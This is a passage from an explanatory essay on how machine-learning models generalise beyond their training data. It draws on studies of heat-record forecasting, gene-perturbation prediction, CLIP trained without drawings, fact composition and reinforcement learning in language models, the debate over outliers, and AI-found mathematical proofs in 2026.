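| Average squared error on those days | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The second forecast is better overall but worse on extremes, and it underestimates larger extremes by more, although nothing in the example is out of support. This can't explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. They also varied the threshold at which a forecast counted as predicting a record. That would cancel a uniform shrinkage like the one in the example, yet the physics-based model still identified records better.

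Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, using heat records from 2022. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The improvements below are for forecasts three days ahead:

| Ensemble | Improvement over the physics-based ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
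|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles also did better when forecasts were scored against weather station temperatures. So the newer models predict local heat records better than the operational physics-based ensemble did that year. Wessel and colleagues add that this does not rule out difficulties beyond the training distribution. A local record is only mildly novel, since a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville. A model could predict many such records by translocation, without predicting a heatwave stronger than any comparable one in its training data.

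### Altering two genes at once

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Testing every pair is impractical, since 100 genes form 4,950 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested whether networks can predict the untested pairs. They used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the networks on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other half, so every test pair was out of combination.

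The simplest serious competitor was the rule for an additive table, which needs no observed pairs once each gene has been altered alone:

$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_{\text{none}}$$

Here $y_A$ lists the activity of all measured genes after gene A is altered, and $y_{\text{none}}$ lists it in unaltered cells. The values are logarithms, so if altering A doubles the activity of some other gene and altering B triples it, the rule predicts that altering both multiplies it by six.

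All seven deep-learning models had substantially larger errors than this rule. Five were foundation models, large networks first trained on measurements from many cells. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were smaller networks designed to predict the effects of alterations.

The additive rule is hard to beat partly because it is usually close to the truth. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear departures from it in 5,035 of 124,000 cases (about 4%), where a case is one measured gene's response to one pair. A more elaborate model could still be useful if it predicted these departures, but none of the seven identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from unaltered cells. The models rarely predicted that two alterations would reinforce each other, and those predictions were even more rarely correct.

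### Genes that training never altered

A gene that nobody altered in training is a harder case, because its column in the table of responses is empty. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two baselines here. One predicts the average response to all the training alterations. The other is a linear model:

$$Y \approx G W P^{\top} + b$$

Each row of $G$ describes a measured gene, each row of $P$ describes an altered gene, $W$ holds the fitted weights and $b$ is the average response. Apart from $b$, this is a bilinear predictor. It can fill an empty column only if the new gene's description comes from something other than that column. The basic version takes it from how the gene responds when biologists alter other genes.

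None of the deep-learning models in this test consistently beat either baseline. The best method was the same linear model, using descriptions of the altered genes taken from another experiment, usually on a different cell type. When the cell types differed, the task can be read as out of combination, although Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues don't use the term. The gene had been altered in one cell type and other genes in the second, so only the pairing of gene and cell type was new. Predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two cell types, just as strong storms helped most when the physics was similar.

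### Which errors should count

Earlier comparisons often used weaker competitors. For new single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) compared GEARS with CPA, with a no-change baseline and with a model that passes effects along an estimated gene network. More recently, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. In *Systema* (2025), simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT across ten data sets.

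However, a prediction with a small average error isn't necessarily useful. Suppose every alteration lowers the same ten genes by one unit, as a general stress response might, and also raises one gene specific to that alteration by one unit. Predicting the average response gets the ten shared changes right but misses the specific one, for a total squared error of about 1. A model that predicts the specific change exactly but only half of each shared change has an error of 2.5. A biologist studying how the effects of the alterations differ would still prefer the second model.

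This argument is a weak defence of several of the models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested, because the predictions of scGPT and two other foundation models did not vary from one alteration to another for most measured genes. But it does matter for newer work. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that simple baselines do better in many benchmarks, while foundation models do better on some measures in several recent ones, and it treats the question as undecided.

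Papers on newer models also use different baselines. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (2025) uses the linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) uses CPA, GEARS, regressions on existing gene descriptions and a no-change baseline. Beating the no-change baseline is much weaker evidence than beating the average response. On the related task of predicting how a known stimulus affects a new group of cells, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on four data sets.

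### What the experimenters could not control

Weather data lack the exact labels that generated images have. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with the European weather centre's operational estimates for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking heat values and the operational estimates contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The choice of dataset affected how the forecasting systems ranked. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble predicted records better than the two AI ensembles at some times of day.

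Some of the gene alterations may not have worked as intended, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not filter out those that left their target gene unchanged. All the data came from cancer cell lines. The 124 measured pairs were a small share of the possible pairs, so the 4% rate of interactions may not hold for the rest.

In the storm experiments, Sun and colleagues could change the data only by removing weather snapshots. The western Pacific accounted for about half of the removed snapshots with strong tropical storms, and the North Atlantic for only 9%. The two regional tests therefore differed both in which ocean's strong storms were missing and in how many strong storms remained.

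## Large pretrained models, whose training support is only partly known

Sun and colleagues could delete every strong storm from a weather model's training data because they had all of the data. Outsiders can rarely do this with a large language or image model, because developers train such models on much of the web and often keep the data private. Even when the data are public, nobody can look through hundreds of millions of images to find which kinds are missing. Web pages, like ordinary street scenes, also have no complete list of factors.

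The strict definition of support doesn't help much. The web contains typing errors, passwords and machine-generated nonsense, so almost any short string may have a tiny probability of appearing there. If so, almost no short question is out of support, but the density ratio can still be enormous. If a kind of question makes up a billionth of the training data and all of the test data, $\kappa$ is at least a billion. With a training risk of 0.01, the upper bound on the test risk is then at least ten million.

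### Outside the hull but inside the support

At the opposite extreme, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that almost every new input is extrapolation in more than about 100 dimensions. They use a geometric definition, which counts an input as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training sample.

A short proof covers the case where $N$ training inputs and one new input all come from the uniform distribution on a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions:

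1. Any point $x$ in the hull is a weighted average of the training inputs $x_i$. Its squared length $|x|^2$ is therefore the same weighted average of the products $x \cdot x_i$, so at least one $x_i$ satisfies $x \cdot x_i \ge |x|^2$.
2. This inequality means that $x$ lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to $x_i$.
3. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2 and so at most $2^{-d}$ of the large ball's volume. Together, the $N$ smaller balls cover the hull, which therefore fills at most $N/2^d$ of the large ball.

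In 100 dimensions, the hull of a trillion training inputs contains less than a billionth of a billionth of the ball. (Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem by which a new input almost surely falls inside the hull once $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$. By the proof above, far more inputs are necessary, which only strengthens their conclusion.)

They found the same pattern in real images. A network trained on photographs described each image with 512 numbers, and they kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of these. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of the training images:

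| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate and that extrapolation does not indicate poor performance. This is true under their hull definition of extrapolation, but it does not show how models perform on inputs outside the support. In the ball example, the training and test distributions are identical, so $\kappa$ is 1 and a predictor has the same risk under both. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, under the hull definition, high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the two distributions match.

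An input can be outside the convex hull of the training sample but still in the support. For example, if all inputs lie on a circle, the hull of a finite sample is a polygon with its corners on the circle, and a new input from the same circle is almost always outside that polygon.

Whether an input lies in the training hull also depends on how the input is represented. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into a small set of numbers, and most test inputs then lay inside the training hull. Even in this representation, hull membership did not seem to be the relevant criterion.

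### Image models trained without drawings

Researchers can regain some control by filtering the training data. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, recognises sketches and paintings much better than older networks trained mostly on photographs. This may be because it learned to generalise from photographs, or because its web data contained many sketches and paintings. One study removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, around 11 million, were sketches, paintings or similar pictures.

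Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. Applying these classifiers to 200 million images gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures and measured how often each model named the object in a test image correctly:

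| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Training on more photographs did not close the gap. On most of the rendition tests, models trained on photographs were only about 40% as accurate as equally large models trained on random web images, across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

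If style is one of the factors, this test is out of support, because a whole style is missing from the training data. The photographs still helped, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of kinds of object, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. At the filter's intended precision of 98%, about a million of the 57 million images might not have been photographs, so removing every rendition could lower accuracy further.

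The recovery in the second row is not evidence of recombination, because ordinary coverage may explain it. The 13 million renditions probably included drawings of most of the test objects. A test of recombination would need training data that includes drawings in general but no drawings of, say, dogs.

### Combining facts that no single source knew

A language model can answer more questions correctly than any of the people who wrote its training data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that this can happen without generalisation beyond the support. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on statements from 100 simulated experts, who each knew only 20% of a set of facts and made different mistakes about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions about the facts correctly. The training data covered all the facts tested, and the experts'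 mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common one and the model only had to choose it.

Another experiment tested questions that no single expert could answer. Suppose one expert writes that Aldra was born in Vesk, and another that the currency of Vesk is the tarn. (These names are invented.) To name the currency of Aldra's birthplace, a model must combine the two facts.

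Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced all the names with fictional ones and divided the facts into 5,000 clusters. Each simulated expert knew one cluster. They trained a language model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also included 80,000 sentences that combined two facts from the same cluster, so that the model could learn the form of such questions. The test questions combined facts from different clusters:

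| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shortcut without combining facts | 20% |
| Direct answer | 34% |
| Direct answer, after training with more varied wording | 37% |
| Answer after naming the intermediate step | over 60% |

The shortcut is to give the most common answer of the right type, such as the most common currency. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so its main difficulty was combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of training sentences that combined facts, but what individual experts know limits the supply of such sentences.

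The direct test is out of combination because each fact is familiar but their pairing is new. Naming the intermediate step, "Vesk", makes the test easier because it splits the unseen question into two that training covered, much as the anchor's answer did in Ousherovitch and Wang's parity test. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore use familiar steps to answer a question that would be a new combination if it answered at once.

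### Learning to compose through reinforcement learning

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each correct answer it gives to a problem. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new skills or only makes it use existing ones more often. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by deleting repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names so that the model could not guess from the names what the functions did.

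The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first learned to apply each function alone. Yuan and colleagues then divided the functions into two groups and gave the model problems in which one function from the first group acts on the output of another. They tested it on the second group:

| | Applied alone | Applied in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First group of functions | in training | in training |
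| Second group of functions | in training | test only |

This is the same arrangement as the robot's three covered blocks. The next table compares reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model trains to imitate its own correct solutions:

| Second stage of training | Pairs of functions | Three functions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | about 0% |
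| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | about 30% |

Only reinforcement learning on pairs performed reasonably well on the missing block. Problems with three functions in a row are also longer than the training pairs, and accuracy fell further, to about 15% for four functions. After this training, the model's most common mistake on three-function problems changed from ignoring part of the problem to applying one of the functions incorrectly.

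With five functions in a row, the trained model's advantage over the untrained model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. Training therefore did more than make the model produce the same correct answers more often, because in that case the untrained model should have caught up given many attempts.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic arithmetic steps; without them, it failed completely.

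The experiment controls which functions the model had combined, but not whether it had already seen other functions combined. Llama's original training data contained computer code, where one function often acts on the output of another. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that such earlier experience can matter. They trained a smaller model on arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, where each problem after the first used the previous answer. The model improved greatly if its earlier training had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included no chains, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

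Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan's result. The difficulty of the training problems may explain part of the difference. Yuan's model was trained on pairs, some of which it could already solve, while the other model started with chains of at least three. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

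Controlling all of the training data can remove doubt about what a model has already seen. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, it could solve held-out problems that the model before this training rarely solved, even with many more attempts. This supports Yuan's conclusion, though the task is much simpler than ordinary language.

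Results on mathematics problems also suggest that practice in combining skills matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well through reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that required two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

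The shape of a combination can matter as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could build expressions of unseen shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and some of the lopsided shapes remained difficult throughout training.

### The dispute about outliers

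Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, argues that neural networks are bad at outliers (inputs unlike their training examples). The argument goes back to his experiments in the 1990s, in which small networks generalised a little beyond their training data but made systematic errors further away. A more recent example is a driverless-car crash involving an overturned double trailer. The computer scientist Phil Koopman suggested that the car's system had not been trained on pictures of one. Marcus argues that a driver needs an abstract rule, such as not running into large objects, even unfamiliar ones, and that neural networks have no good way to learn such rules.

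The opposing view is that few inputs are true outliers if the training data are broad enough. An overturned trailer, for example, is not an outlier if the data include overturned trailers. If the data include only overturned cars and upright trailers, just the combination is new, although the camera image may still differ from the images the network was trained on.

The CLIP experiment supports part of each view. Training on 57 million photographs was a poor substitute for training on drawings, as Marcus would expect. But replacing some of the photographs with drawings more than doubled accuracy on drawings, without changing the network or adding built-in rules. The failure is therefore a practical problem rather than a permanent limit for a developer who can collect the missing data. Collecting data doesn't help with events that nobody has recorded, or when rare cases are too numerous for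 any dataset to include them all.

The composition experiments are harder to reconcile with a strong version of Marcus's claim. Yuan's model solved most problems that paired functions it had never combined in training, so it had learned something more general than the training pairs. But its accuracy fell quickly as the chains grew longer, whereas a program that applied the rules exactly would have made no errors at any length.

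"Outlier" can mean a rare input, an unseen value or an unseen combination, and the evidence differs for each. When the training data are secret, a sceptic can attribute almost any success to similar examples in the data, and an optimist can attribute almost any failure to their absence. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, but so far they have used models much smaller than the best current ones.

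### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The best current models can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. This result, presented in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also settles the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle.

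*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another OpenAI release from October, with full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, so the models could do more than search for exceptions. Gowers (2026) had already noted in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that models could prove difficult theorems as well as find counterexamples, but had no good account of which problems suited them.

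Such results are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have read, since no complete solution existed for them to copy. They do not show whether the models combined familiar components in new ways or went further outside their training support. That depends partly on what counts as a component. A formal proof applies a small set of logical rules many times, so if the rules are the components, every proof is a new arrangement of familiar ones, but the first proof of any theorem is entirely new if a whole proof counts as one component. Neither classification explains much about how the model found the proof.

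A more useful question is whether a proof only combined techniques from the training data or needed a technique absent from it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers, but an idea can be new to mathematicians and still combine known techniques. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* points out that a passage in one of OpenAI's proofs closely resembles an older paper that the proof does not cite. This resemblance suggests, at most, that one step of the proof was familiar.

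Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objects that OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor its training data. The release might therefore be a step towards general intelligence, or it might depend on synthetic data and on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If a developer trains a model on large numbers of machine-generated proofs, the model's training support may extend well beyond published mathematics, and even someone with a complete library of it could not tell what was new to the model.

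A model can also solve an open problem even if its risk, the average error over all its predictions, is high. Suppose it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can identify it. A driverless car can't use this method, because it has to act on its first answer.

A developer could test whether a model can find new proof techniques by removing one from the training data and checking whether the model still proves theorems that need it. This would be like training CLIP without drawings, but the filtering would be harder because the same technique can appear under different names and notation across fields. A classifier can usually recognise a drawing by its texture.
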